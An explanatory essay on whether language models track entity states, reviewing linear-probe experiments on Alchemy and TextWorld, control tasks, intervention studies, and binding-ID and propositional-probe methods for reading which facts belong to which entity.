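Li and colleagues didn't trace the attention heads, but the architecture permits an update that could work as follows. In a lower layer, attention at the last word of "Drain 2 from beaker 3" collects "drain" and "2", so that position holds the whole instruction. In a higher layer, a head at "blue" produces a query that matches the key at that position, because both contain information about the third beaker. The head copies the instruction to position 22. The feed-forward block there combines "4 blue" with "remove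 2", and a probe can read "2 blue" from the resulting vector.

A second instruction makes the task harder. If the next instruction is to pour beaker 3 into beaker 5, the model has to compute the result of the draining before it can update the description of beaker 5. Each such step may require another layer, and BART-base's encoder has only six. This may be one reason the probe made more errors as the number of instructions grew.

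Training doesn't require the model to put the result in the description. The encoder could leave "4 blue" in the description and "remove 2" in the instruction, and the decoder, which can attend to both, could combine them. The scores at the color word show that the encoder does at least some of the combining. They don't show that the result ends up only in the description, because Li and colleagues moved the localizer only among the opening descriptions and never tested the words "beaker 3" in the instruction. The Alchemy experiment does show that the contents are not equally readable from every beaker's description.

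### Reading the chest from the key

Game transcripts have no fixed eight-token slots, so in the TextWorld experiment Li and colleagues randomly mapped each entity to another and probed every proposition at the mentions of that other entity. If the chest is mapped to the old key, the probe classifies open(chest) from the average of all the tokens that mention the old key. For a relation, they replaced both entities. The test covers only cases in which the entity and its replacement both appear in the transcript, and they rescored the ordinary probe on these cases.

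Remapping the probe lowered the share of whole states it got right from 53.8 to 50.4 percent for T5, and left it at 50.2 percent for BART. Per-entity scores fell from 94.6 to 93.2 for T5 and from 91.3 to 88.9 for BART. If each entity's state were stored only at its own mentions, the remapped probe should have done no better than guessing. Li and colleagues still conclude that the state is "(roughly) localized" to the entity's mentions, to a degree that depends on the data and the model.

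The per-entity drop in accuracy looks larger as a share of the errors. With the wrong mentions, BART's error rate rises from 8.7 to 11.1 percent and T5's from 5.4 to 6.8, which is about a quarter more errors in both models. The right mentions have a small advantage.

High base rates explain part of this. On the full test set, always naming an entity's most frequent final state is right for 81.8 percent of entities, which leaves little room for a drop. The probe can easily learn such a rule because the proposition is part of its input. Suppose the localizer returned the same useless vector $c$ for every text. The score for label $k$ would be

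$$s_k(\phi) = \mathrm{embed}(\phi)^{\top} W_k\, c + u_k = \mathrm{embed}(\phi)^{\top} w_k + u_k, \qquad w_k = W_k c$$

This no longer depends on the text, but the probe can still choose a label for each proposition based on its wording. For example, it could learn that doors are usually closed.

Base rates can't explain the scores for whole states, however. The most-frequent-state rule gets 1.8 percent of them right on the full test set, and a random network gets 11.3 percent. The remapped probe gets about half right, which requires predicting the state of every entity in a text correctly from mentions of other entities. The tokens that mention the old key must therefore contain information about the chest that is specific to this transcript.

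The whole-state score misses some of the damage from remapping, though, because it depends almost entirely on the relations. With BART on the full test set, the ordinary probe got all properties right in 94.5 percent of texts, all relations right in only 49.6 percent, and everything right in 48.7 percent, so fewer than one text in a hundred failed because of properties alone. If a text already has a relation wrong, its score doesn't change when remapping makes a property wrong as well. This may explain why BART's per-entity score fell while its whole-state score stayed the same.

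The probe does worst on relations between rooms. Their layout is fixed, but whether the kitchen's position counts as known varies, largely with how far the player has explored. The player's progress is a fact about the whole game, and there is no obvious reason for it to be stored at the word "kitchen". It could be read just as well from mentions of a key that the player picks up late in the game.

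The states of objects also depend on one another. If the player has taken the key out of the chest, the chest must have been open at that moment. A probe that reads only the key's state can therefore predict open(chest) correctly unless the player has since closed the chest. It would succeed because the two facts tend to occur together, not because the chest's state is stored at "old key" in any useful sense.

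The encoder's two-way attention allows information to spread between tokens, but it isn't enough to explain the spreading. BART and T5 have the same attention in Alchemy, where probes on the amount and color words of a wrong beaker score close to the baseline. The different result in TextWorld must come from the texts themselves, from what the models learned by fine-tuning on them, or from how the experiment probes the models. The TextWorld probe averages over every mention of an object, which covers many places in a transcript, often right next to words about other objects, whereas the Alchemy probes read one token at a fixed distance. Spillover like that seen at "the" after the right beaker's comma would therefore help the TextWorld probe much more.

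### Relations from one side

For relations such as in(old key, chest), Li and colleagues also trained a probe to label the relation correctly from the key's mentions alone and from the chest's mentions alone. Each score is the percentage of texts in which every proposition of the given type was labeled correctly.

| | Relations, BART | Relations, T5 | Properties, BART | Properties, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
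| One entity at a time | 41.4 | 55.5 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| Both entities for relations | 49.6 | 54.4 | 94.5 | 98.5 |

On relations, a random network scores 21.9 and a baseline that assumes nothing changes scores 30.1. In T5, a probe on the tokens that mention one entity recovers a relation as well as a probe on the tokens that mention both. T5 therefore encodes the relation at both entities. For example, finding that a key is related to a chest from the tokens for the key is no reason to expect that information to be missing from the tokens for the chest.

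BART scores 8.2 points lower on relations when the probe reads only one entity. Scores also differ on properties, where missing information can't be the cause. A property such as open(chest) has only one entity, so both probes read the same tokens for it, yet their scores differ by 11.3 points for BART and 7.6 for T5. Li and colleagues suggest that the one-entity probe has a harder task because it must read every proposition about the chest from a single vector, including in(key, chest), in(apple, chest) and open(chest), while far fewer propositions have to be read from a vector for the pair of apple and chest. The same difficulty could explain BART's lower score on relations, so that score doesn't necessarily mean that each entity holds only part of the relation.

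This result also makes the remapping less surprising. If the tokens of "old key" hold the key's relation to the chest, then they already hold some information about the chest that a probe for the chest's state could use.

### First mention or last mention

The text of a game may mention an object many times. Li and colleagues compared the average over all its mentions with the first alone and the last alone, this time on the full test set. In the table, the first number is for BART and the second is for T5.

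| Mentions read | Entities | Whole states |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93.6 / 95.9 | 49.6 / 51.5 |
| All, averaged | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Last | 96.5 / 97.6 | 55.1 / 58.6 |

Probing the last mention gives the best result in every column, and including earlier mentions in the average makes the result worse. For whole states, the last mention beats the first by 5.5 points in BART and 7.1 in T5. The gap may be larger for objects mentioned more than once, since an object mentioned only once has the same tokens as its first and last mention.

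Per-entity accuracies are similar at first and final mentions, which Andreas takes to mean that the models keep the information at all the mentions. But for BART, the share of texts with at least one wrong property falls from 11.5 percent at the first mention to 3.5 percent at the last. So the encoder carries later changes back to the first mention, but incompletely.

A game transcript often mentions an object because something has just happened to it. The last mention of the chest may be in "You open the chest", which nearly states the proposition the probe has to judge. Andreas thinks the probe is reading something like the most recent text about an object, together with its implications. Such a record would be less than a full model of the situation, but it would have to include more than the words themselves. For example, taking a key from the chest changes what the chest contains.

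A simpler explanation is that the last mention of any object tends to come late in the transcript, close to the latest events, and a probe may read every object's state more accurately from tokens there. Separating the two explanations would require probing the chest's state at the last mention of some other object, but Li and colleagues remapped only the average over all mentions. T5's score on whole states drops by 3.4 points when the probe reads the wrong entity and by 7.1 when it reads the first mention instead of the last. The two comparisons use different test cases, but they suggest that in TextWorld it matters more when a token occurs than which object it names.

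### One card per entity

In their slides, Li and colleagues compare language models to file cards, an image from the linguist Irene Heim. In Heim's 1983 theory, a listener keeps a card for each person or thing in a conversation and writes on it whatever the speaker adds. A locked door that leads east gets a card with both facts, and the listener updates the card when somebody opens the door.

The Alchemy results fit fairly well with the idea that a model stores an entity's state in the words that mention it. A probe can read a beaker's state from its opening description, and later instructions change what the probe reads there. This information is mostly in the amount and color words, especially in BART. The label "the third beaker" carries much less of it unless the instructions follow a template. The experiment doesn't show whether the instructions also hold copies of the beakers' states.

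The idea that each entity's state is stored separately in its own mentions fits TextWorld poorly. A probe can read most of a chest's state from the mentions of a key, and relations between the two can be read from the mentions of either. The mentions of both objects may contain the same information, or the probe may be inferring one object's state from the other's. The remapping experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A stricter version would score only propositions that can't be inferred from the state of the entity whose mentions are substituted. If the probe reads the mentions of a drawer, for instance, it could be tested on whether the player has eaten an apple that was never in the drawer.

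## Could the probe succeed without the model tracking or using the state?

In Alchemy, a probe on a beaker's opening description beats every baseline, but this doesn't prove that BART and T5 keep track of the beakers. The probe might rely on uneven label frequencies or the traces of a single word such as "drain". Even if the encoder's vectors contain a beaker's current state, the decoder may not use that information to generate the next instruction.

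### What a control task rules out

Because a probe trains on the correct answers, it may learn to produce them while using little information from the language model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the control task to check for this. They assign each word a random label that stays the same throughout the data, so "dog" might always be a 7. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's label. Jin and Rinard recount in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) that probes on some tasks are about as accurate with random labels as with real ones.

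Li and colleagues note that a probe pointed at the wrong entity works in a similar way. The labels have the same format and frequencies, and the probe has just as many weights to memorize them with, but the words are no longer connected to the label. In Alchemy, accuracy at the amount and color words then fell to about what one gets without any model, so label frequencies and the probe's own capacity can't explain the Alchemy scores.

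But a probe that only copied the initial contents would also pass this test, so the results that matter are those for beakers whose contents changed.

In TextWorld, the wrong-entity probe did almost as well as the ordinary one. With random labels, such a result would mean that the probe had learned the labels itself. Here it's ambiguous, because the mentions of a key may contain information about the chest.

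### The trivial cases

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalyzed the Alchemy results and concluded that most of the reported accuracy comes from beakers that require no tracking. They count two groups as trivial. In 62.7 percent of cases, the beaker's contents are the same as at the start, so copying the initial state is enough. In another 24.9 percent, the beaker starts with some liquid and ends up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" whatever the beaker held before.

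The remaining 12.4 percent of cases include beakers that someone has partly drained or poured something into. The probe was right on 86.8 percent of the trivial cases and 3.1 percent of the others.

The error analysis by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Whenever the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it predicted either "empty" or the initial contents. A probe that read a running record of amounts would sometimes be off by one, predicting "3 blue" for "2 blue", but this probe never made that error. It seems to read little more than what the beaker held at the start and whether it has since been emptied.

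This weakens what seemed the best evidence for tracking, that the probe on BART got 55.4 percent of changed beakers right. Two thirds of the changed beakers had become empty. If Kim and Schuster's 3.1 percent also holds for this probe, it got about 81 percent of the emptied beakers right and almost none of the other changes. Its lead of 12.3 points over the no-change rule could come entirely from emptied beakers. Labeling every emptied beaker "empty" and the rest "no change" would get 87.6 percent right, far more than either model's probe.

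Recognizing an emptied beaker isn't trivial. "Drain 2 from beaker 3" empties the beaker only if it held 2, and "throw out the orange beaker" doesn't specify which beaker is orange. More importantly, the probe reads the opening description, not the instruction, so the encoder has to carry the information that a beaker was emptied to the description of that beaker. The wrong-beaker test shows that it doesn't carry this information equally to all the descriptions. A network with random weights but the same attention mechanism and input text beats the no-change rule by only 2.2 points, so training teaches the encoder to mark the right beaker as emptied. This is a modest kind of tracking, and the linear probe gives almost no evidence of anything beyond it.

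The 3.1 percent may also understate what BART and T5 can do. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the setup or the models are at fault. They point out that Alchemy also requires arithmetic and knowledge of how colors mix (red and green make brown), so a model could record which liquids went into a beaker and still not work out the result. Or the model may represent the result in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

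Toshniwal and colleagues trained BART-base, a model of the same size, to write out the beakers' states as well as the next instruction, and it got 92.2 percent of beakers right. Even if all its mistakes were on nontrivial cases, it must have got at least 37 percent of those right. Such a model can therefore learn the task if its training includes the states. It is uncertain how much of this ability a model gets from training only to predict instructions.

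Kim and Schuster also object to the TextWorld scores. Some propositions are true in every game, and for those that vary, always guessing the most common answer is right 88.5 percent of the time, which makes T5's 96.9 percent less impressive. The objection is weaker for the scores on whole states, where the probe scores far higher than both a random network and guessing the most common answers.

### Tests without trivial cases

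Kim and Schuster wrote a new test of whether language models can track entities and looked only at the models' answers. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". The contents are random, and no operation empties a box in one go, so no single word reveals the answer.

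Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated each box's initial contents and ignored the operations. Among the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guesses among objects mentioned together with the box. After seven changes to a box, GPT-3.5 still named the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases.

Later studies adopted the distinction. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) uses the same boxes and reports accuracy by the number of operations that affect the queried box, which separates out the cases with zero operations. Tang and colleagues also think a test must include changes of state to reveal nontrivial tracking.

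Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, repeat the earlier judgment of the 2021 probe but find entity tracking in much smaller models. They replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which people carry objects from place to place, and asked where an object ended up. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well as human readers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every difficulty level, while people's accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2 percent on the simplest stories to 65.0 percent on those with three objects. The models could also track objects whose names were replaced with invented words, so they weren't relying on where those objects are usually found.

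Little doubt remains that language models can track entities, but the tests that support this score only the model's answer. A model could work out that answer when the question arrives, so the tests can't show whether the state was already stored at the entity's tokens.

### Changing the rules of the world

A stronger probe could also learn to carry out the instructions itself if the hidden states contain a record of them. Jin and Rinard propose a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the language model has learned.

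One experiment used a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on a million short programs that steer a robot across an eight-by-eight grid. Each training text shows the program's actions and the grid before and after the program runs, but never the grids in between. The probe has to read where the robot is after each action, which way it faces and whether there is a rock in front of it.

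For comparison, Jin and Rinard relabeled the same programs under different rules. In the altered world, "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward and "move" makes it turn right. If the probe works out the robot's position itself, it should learn both sets of labels equally well, since the two sets of rules are equally hard. If the language model has worked out the position under the true rules, the probe should learn the true labels more easily.

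To make this precise, call the true rules $M$ and the altered ones $M'$. Let $\mathrm{acc}(A, B)$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from texts generated by rules $A$ and the probe trains and is scored on labels from rules $B$. The contribution of the language model's learning is

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$$

The second term is expensive, because it requires training another language model in the altered world. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing $M'$ so that

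$$\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M, M) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$$

They call such an $M'$ a valid baseline. From the second inequality it follows that

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M', M) \ \ge\ \mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M')$$

Computing the right-hand side takes only one language model and two probes. If the result is positive, the language model has contributed something. The first inequality gives the same guarantee with the two sets of rules swapped.

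By the end of training, every probe tested scored higher under the original rules than under the altered ones, but the difference was much smaller than the plain accuracy. For grids after six to ten actions, which the model had seen as end results in training, a probe with two hidden layers scored about 51 percent, 15 points more than under the altered rules. For grids after fewer or more actions, which the model had never seen, the probe scored about 58 percent, but this was only 7 points more than under the altered rules, so less of this higher score came from the language model.

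The altered rules have to differ enough from the true ones. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the difference disappeared, because the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one and the labels are very similar.

In Alchemy, one could compute the labels as if "drain" meant "fill". But BART learned "drain" from ordinary text, and nobody can say what that text would look like if the word meant "fill". Jin and Rinard acknowledge their method is difficult to apply outside artificial data. The random network and the wrong-beaker test remain the best available controls for the beakers.

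### Information and use

Even if the encoder marks a beaker's description when the beaker becomes empty, the mark might not affect anything the model writes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two conditions that philosophers use to determine what an internal state represents. The information condition requires that the state occur when a certain thing is the case. The use condition requires that the state drive further processing and behavior in a way that fits that thing being the case. A mark that appears whenever beaker 3 is empty meets the information condition, and it also meets the use condition if it stops the model from pouring liquid out of beaker 3.

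Probing tests only for information. Chalmers cites the work of Li and colleagues as an example of reading whole propositions from a network, and says that its success at least tends to suggest that the network represents them. He also reports the standard objection that correlations are cheap. An intervention adds evidence of use, because it changes the internal state and leaves the text alone. (Causal tracing, a method for locating facts learned in training, relies almost entirely on use.)

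Many philosophers doubt that either condition is enough by itself. In Chalmers's account, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Likewise, if a model stops pouring from one of the beakers, it may have recorded that the beaker is empty, or only that the last instruction was about that beaker.

### Swapping one beaker's vectors

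Li and colleagues intervened on BART and T5 to test whether the models use the state. They fine-tuned the models on artificial Alchemy texts, whose fixed wording lets a program check every instruction the models write.

1. Write two texts with the same opening description of all the beakers. The first text ends with an instruction that drains everything from beaker 1, and the second with one that drains everything from beaker 2.
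2. Run the encoder on both. The opening words are identical, but the different endings give them different vectors.
3. Take the vectors from the first text and replace those for the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding vectors from the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture, and check whether it could be carried out if both beakers were empty.

No real text produces this mixture. Its only instruction still drains beaker 1, so any sign that beaker 2 is empty must come from the swapped vectors. An instruction counts as consistent with an empty beaker if it doesn't drain, pour or mix that beaker.

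The table gives the percentage of instructions that were consistent with each situation, for BART first and then T5.

| Vectors given to the decoder | Both beakers empty | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Second text | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Mixture | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

The swap raised the share of instructions that fit two empty beakers to 57.7 percent for BART and 75.4 percent for T5. That is nearly three times BART's best figure for an unmixed text and about twice T5's, so the decoder uses something in the vectors of a beaker's description.

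The last column also gives some evidence about where this information is. With the first text, 40.8 percent of T5's instructions were consistent with beaker 2 being empty, and with the second text, which drains it, 87.2 percent were. Swapping only the vectors of one description raised the first figure to 84.5 percent, which is 94 percent of the way to the second. For BART, the same calculation gives 65 percent. Nearly all of the drain instruction's effect on T5's later behavior can therefore pass through the description of the drained beaker, while in BART some of the effect seems to depend on other tokens, perhaps those of the instruction itself.

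The swap reduced the share of instructions consistent with beaker 1 being empty by 9.5 points for BART and 6.2 for T5. One possible reason is that the swapped-in vectors come from a text in which beaker 1 is still full and retain some information about that.

Kim and Schuster object that every instruction in the experiment drains a beaker completely. The result shows that the word "drain" changes the vectors of the description and that this affects the next instruction. It doesn't show that these vectors hold the beaker's full state, including its amount and color. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with operations whose wording doesn't reveal the result. For instance, if the second text drained 1 unit from a beaker with 3, a decoder that used the full state should still be able to generate an instruction to drain 2 more, but not 3. A decoder that merely avoids recently mentioned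 beakers would generate neither instruction.

The intervention therefore confirms only that the decoder uses the information the probe reads well, which is whether the beaker has been emptied. It doesn't confirm that the decoder uses the direction the probe found, because it replaces entire vectors, including information the probe ignores. Chalmers describes a closer link between probing and intervention in a study by a different team, Kenneth Li and others, of a network that plays the board game Othello. They used a probe to find how the network encodes the color of the piece on a square. When they changed the encoding from black to white, the network made moves that fitted a white piece.

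### Choosing a valid next instruction

Toshniwal and colleagues came to a more negative conclusion with a test that did not alter the model's vectors. They fine-tuned BART-base on the Alchemy texts with human-written instructions, as Li and colleagues had done for their main experiments. They then made 100 test items with a known set of possible next instructions. For each item, the model assigned a probability to each of 100 candidate sentences, which included both valid and invalid instructions (Toshniwal, 2022, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*). An item counted as correct if the most probable sentence was an instruction that could be carried out.

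Picking a candidate at random gives a valid instruction 45.56 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.65. BART scored 48 percent, about half a standard deviation above chance. According to Toshniwal and colleagues, either the model fails to track the state or it can't use the state to predict the next sentence.

They then trained two versions with access to the true states. One learned to write either the current state or the next instruction, and it chose a valid instruction 70 percent of the time. The other learned, in some of its training examples, to write the state before the instruction, and it reached 74 percent. Neither version saw the current state during the test, so the improvement came from training. The improvement also shows that the test can detect use of the state in a model of this size.

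The model that scored 70 percent also had information it didn't fully use. When asked for the beakers' states, it got 92.2 percent of them right. An instruction involves at most two beakers, so if the model had fully used this information, about 85 percent or more of its choices should have been valid ($0.922^2 \approx 0.85$). The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different test items, but a gap of 15 points is large.

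With only 100 items, the test can't rule out a small effect. A score of 48 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so BART's true rate of valid choices might be 55 percent but is very unlikely to be 70.

### Do the two results conflict?

The evidence that BART's outputs reflect the state is mixed. In the swapping experiment, BART hardly ever tried to use a beaker that had just been drained, even with its vectors unaltered. After the first text, 96.2 percent of its instructions were consistent with beaker 1 being empty, but only 24.1 percent were after the second. In the test by Toshniwal and colleagues, however, BART's choices were close to random.

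However, the two models were trained differently. Li and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on artificial instructions for this experiment, and a probe recovers the beakers' contents more accurately from a model trained this way than from one trained on human-written instructions. People's wording varies more, which makes it harder for a model to learn what can come next.

The tests also demand different things. To do well in the swapping experiment, a model only has to leave an emptied beaker alone. A valid instruction in the other test may depend on exact amounts, and on the linear probe's evidence, these are what the encoder fails to keep up to date. There is a difference in scoring too. Li and colleagues compared the same decoder with and without the swapped vectors, so they could detect an influence that is far from perfect. Toshniwal and colleagues required the single most probable sentence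 to be valid, and the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its wording is. An influence of the state may be real and still too weak to outweigh these. (The versions trained on states had the same handicap, so it can't be overwhelming.)

The results are therefore compatible, since BART can use the fact that a beaker has just become empty without using the beakers' states in general. To settle the question, researchers would have to run both tests on the same model and include partly drained beakers in the swaps.

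### Do hidden states hold more than the model says?

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that unused information is also common in newer models, although it studies the correctness of answers and reads the last token of an answer, not the tokens of an entity. The researchers gave five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters questions, each followed by a possible answer. From 50 questions, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers at roughly two thirds of the model's depth. They then scored new answers along this direction and compared the scores with the probability the model assigns to each answer.

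On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, answers chosen from the hidden states were right 72 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 percent for answers chosen from the models' own probabilities. On science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, using the hidden states raised accuracy by about 10 to 32 percentage points.

The results depend heavily on what they subtract. Armstrong and colleagues also tried the difference between a question with its right answer and the same question with no answer. This direction was more consistent across questions, but for Gemma-2-2B it found the right answer in only 27.6 percent of cases, compared with 66.5 percent for the contrast between right and wrong answers. The more consistent direction mostly encoded the presence of an answer. A strong signal in the hidden states can thus reflect something other than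 the property of interest, which is the same problem that control tasks address.

That danger may affect the main result too. The direction is computed from 50 labeled examples, while the model's probabilities don't use those labels. If the wrong answers on TruthfulQA share a style, the direction could pick up that style. In the three smaller models, a direction computed from TruthfulQA improved TruthfulQA scores by 38 to 45 points, but one computed from the science questions improved them by only 5 to 13, a suspiciously large gap. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models encode different kinds of correctness in nearly independent directions. But cues specific to each benchmark would produce a similar pattern. Showing the model the answers without the questions could test for such cues.

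The advantage also disappeared when the models had to produce the answers. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each trivia question and used the direction from the science questions to select one. The selected answer was right 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's ordinary answer and 46.7 percent for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the result to the format, since the generated answers were longer and looser than the ones used to find the direction.

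## How does a model keep the facts about two entities apart?

Suppose one probe detects names and another detects countries, and we run both on every token of "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." They detect Alice, Laos, Bob and Peru, but they would detect the same four words if Alice lived in Peru and Bob in Laos. So even perfect probes for single words can't recover the proposition lives-in(Alice, Laos). Recovering it also requires the binding between "Alice" and "Laos", the mark that they belong together.

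The model needs such a mark in its hidden states too if it is to answer a question about where Bob lives.

### Content plus binding

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for it in texts where, for example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand. A question then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, and adds a vector for that label to both members of the pair. For the example with Laos and Peru, the hidden states would be

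$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = f_A(\text{Laos}) + b_A(1)$$
$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad Z_{\text{Peru}} = f_A(\text{Peru}) + b_A(2)$$

Here $f$ is the content part and $b$ is the binding part. The subscripts distinguish entity from attribute, because names and countries may have different vectors for the same label. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same label as Bob.

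Feng and Steinhardt tested two predictions of this account on LLaMA-30B. The first, factorizability, is that the hidden states at a token hold its content, its binding ID, and nothing else that affects the answer. If so, when researchers replace the hidden states of the first country in one text with those of the first country in another, the model should link the new country to the first person in the original text, and it did. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced a name and its country together, a question about the new name led to the new country, while a question about the old name gave all the countries roughly equal probability. They kept the hidden states of the other tokens unchanged, so the new country could not affect the answer through later tokens.

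For names, the binding information was fairly local but spread over two tokens, the name and the token after it ("lives" in the example), so they had to replace both.

The second prediction, position independence, is that the answer depends on the binding IDs and not on where the vectors are in the text. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention layer, so researchers can change a hidden state's apparent position without changing the hidden state itself. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names past each other. If position alone linked a name to a country, the answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. When they moved the countries, a country at a later position became slightly more probable, whichever person the question was about.

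A more direct test changes only the binding part. Feng and Steinhardt could not isolate $b_A(1)$ or $b_A(2)$, but they could estimate the difference. They took the hidden state of the second country minus that of the first and averaged over 500 samples with different countries. The content cancels out, which leaves

$$\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their labels without changing the countries. The same can be done with the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that fits the original text.

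| Binding parts swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between two answers would score about 50 percent, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both kinds of label restored the original pairs, and the model answered correctly again. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

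The binding vectors also carry over between kinds of text. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding information, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 percent). Adding difference vectors computed from sentences about favorite foods raised accuracy to 80 percent, and vectors from sentences about colored shapes raised it to 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for vectors from the original kind of text. Vectors from a version that lists both names before both countries reached 87 percent, so the vectors don't simply mark which name and country appear in the same sentence.

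Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and swaps worked better in larger models. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a binding task and attribute binding IDs to varied training data. They found a signature of them even in plain multilayer perceptrons, which lack a transformer's attention layers.

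### Reading whole propositions

If content and binding are separate parts of a vector, a probe can read each one and combine them into a proposition. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), using Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each of their texts contains six propositions, which describe where two people live, what they like to eat and what they do for work. Their probe outputs a list of propositions, whereas the 2021 probe needed the proposition as part of its input.

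It has one content probe for each domain: names, countries, foods and occupations. For each value $i$ in a domain, such as Peru, the probe has a direction $u_i$. This is the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all values in the domain. At each token, the probe returns

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i\ u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i\ u_i \cdot Z > h \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

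The symbol $\bot$ is a null value, meaning that the token represents nothing in this domain. For example, a country probe should return $\bot$ at "lives". The null value lets the probe also serve as a localizer, because we can run it on every token in the text and keep only those where it returns something other than $\bot$.

To train these directions, Feng and colleagues had to determine which tokens represent a value, since their labels only specified which values occur somewhere in the text. They compared pairs of texts that differ in one value, such as "Greg lives in Singapore" and the same sentence with Switzerland. Let $M$ be the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers when the model has to name Greg's country. For the hidden state at position $s$ and layer $\ell$, they computed

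$$A_{s,\ell} = (Z'_{s,\ell} - Z_{s,\ell})^{\top}\, \nabla_{Z_{s,\ell}} M$$

where $Z$ comes from the first text and $Z'$ from the second. The gradient gives the effect on $M$ of a small change in this hidden state, so the product estimates the effect of replacing it with the one from the other text. The scores were highest in the middle layers, at the token that names the value. For foods, which take up two tokens, they were highest at the second. Feng and colleagues therefore read content at layer 20 of 40.

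The lookup then works in three steps. It collects the tokens at which the name probe returns a name. It collects the tokens at which any other probe returns a value. For each of those values, it picks the name whose hidden state has the highest binding similarity with the value's hidden state:

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

The columns of $U$ are directions that carry binding information, and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains their strengths. So $U^{\top}Z$ keeps only the binding part of a hidden state, and $d$ compares the binding parts of two hidden states from layer 15.

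The actual lists of names and countries don't include Alice, Bob or Laos, but suppose they did. The name probe returns Alice and Bob at their own tokens and the null value elsewhere. The country probe returns Laos and Peru. Suppose also that there are only two binding directions, with strengths 2 and 1, and that the four tokens have these invented binding parts:

$$\text{Alice } (1.0,\ 0.2), \quad \text{Laos } (0.8,\ -0.1), \quad \text{Bob } (-0.9,\ 0.3), \quad \text{Peru } (-0.7,\ 0.1)$$

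The similarity of Alice and Laos is $4 \times 1.0 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2 \times (-0.1) = 3.18$. The same formula gives the other three similarities.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Laos | 3.18 | −2.91 |
| Peru | −2.78 | 2.55 |

Alice has the higher value in the row for Laos and Bob has the higher value in the row for Peru, so the lookup returns lives-in(Alice, Laos) and lives-in(Bob, Peru). The lookup gets the predicate without using the word "lives", because in these texts a country can only be where somebody lives.

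### Finding the binding directions

The hard part is finding the matrix $U$. Feng and colleagues looked for it by measuring the effects of changing the model's hidden states, since a matrix fitted to pairs of tokens that belong together would capture only the binding vectors that occur in the collected texts.

They start with a text about two people and move the binding parts of both names to the midpoint between them, and likewise for the countries. The two pairs now have the same mark, so the model has to guess. They then add a vector $x$ to the first name and subtract it from the second, and do the same to the countries with a vector $y$. $F(x, y)$ is the probability of the right country, averaged over questions about both people. With no added vectors, it is 0.5. A change to the names alone shouldn't help, because the countries still can't be told apart, and the reverse also holds. $F$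 should therefore rise only if $x$ and $y$ match, which for small changes gives

$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + x^{\top} H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$$

$H$ is part of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The singular value decomposition $H = U S V^{\top}$ ranks the directions in $H$ by singular value, and Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 of 5,120.

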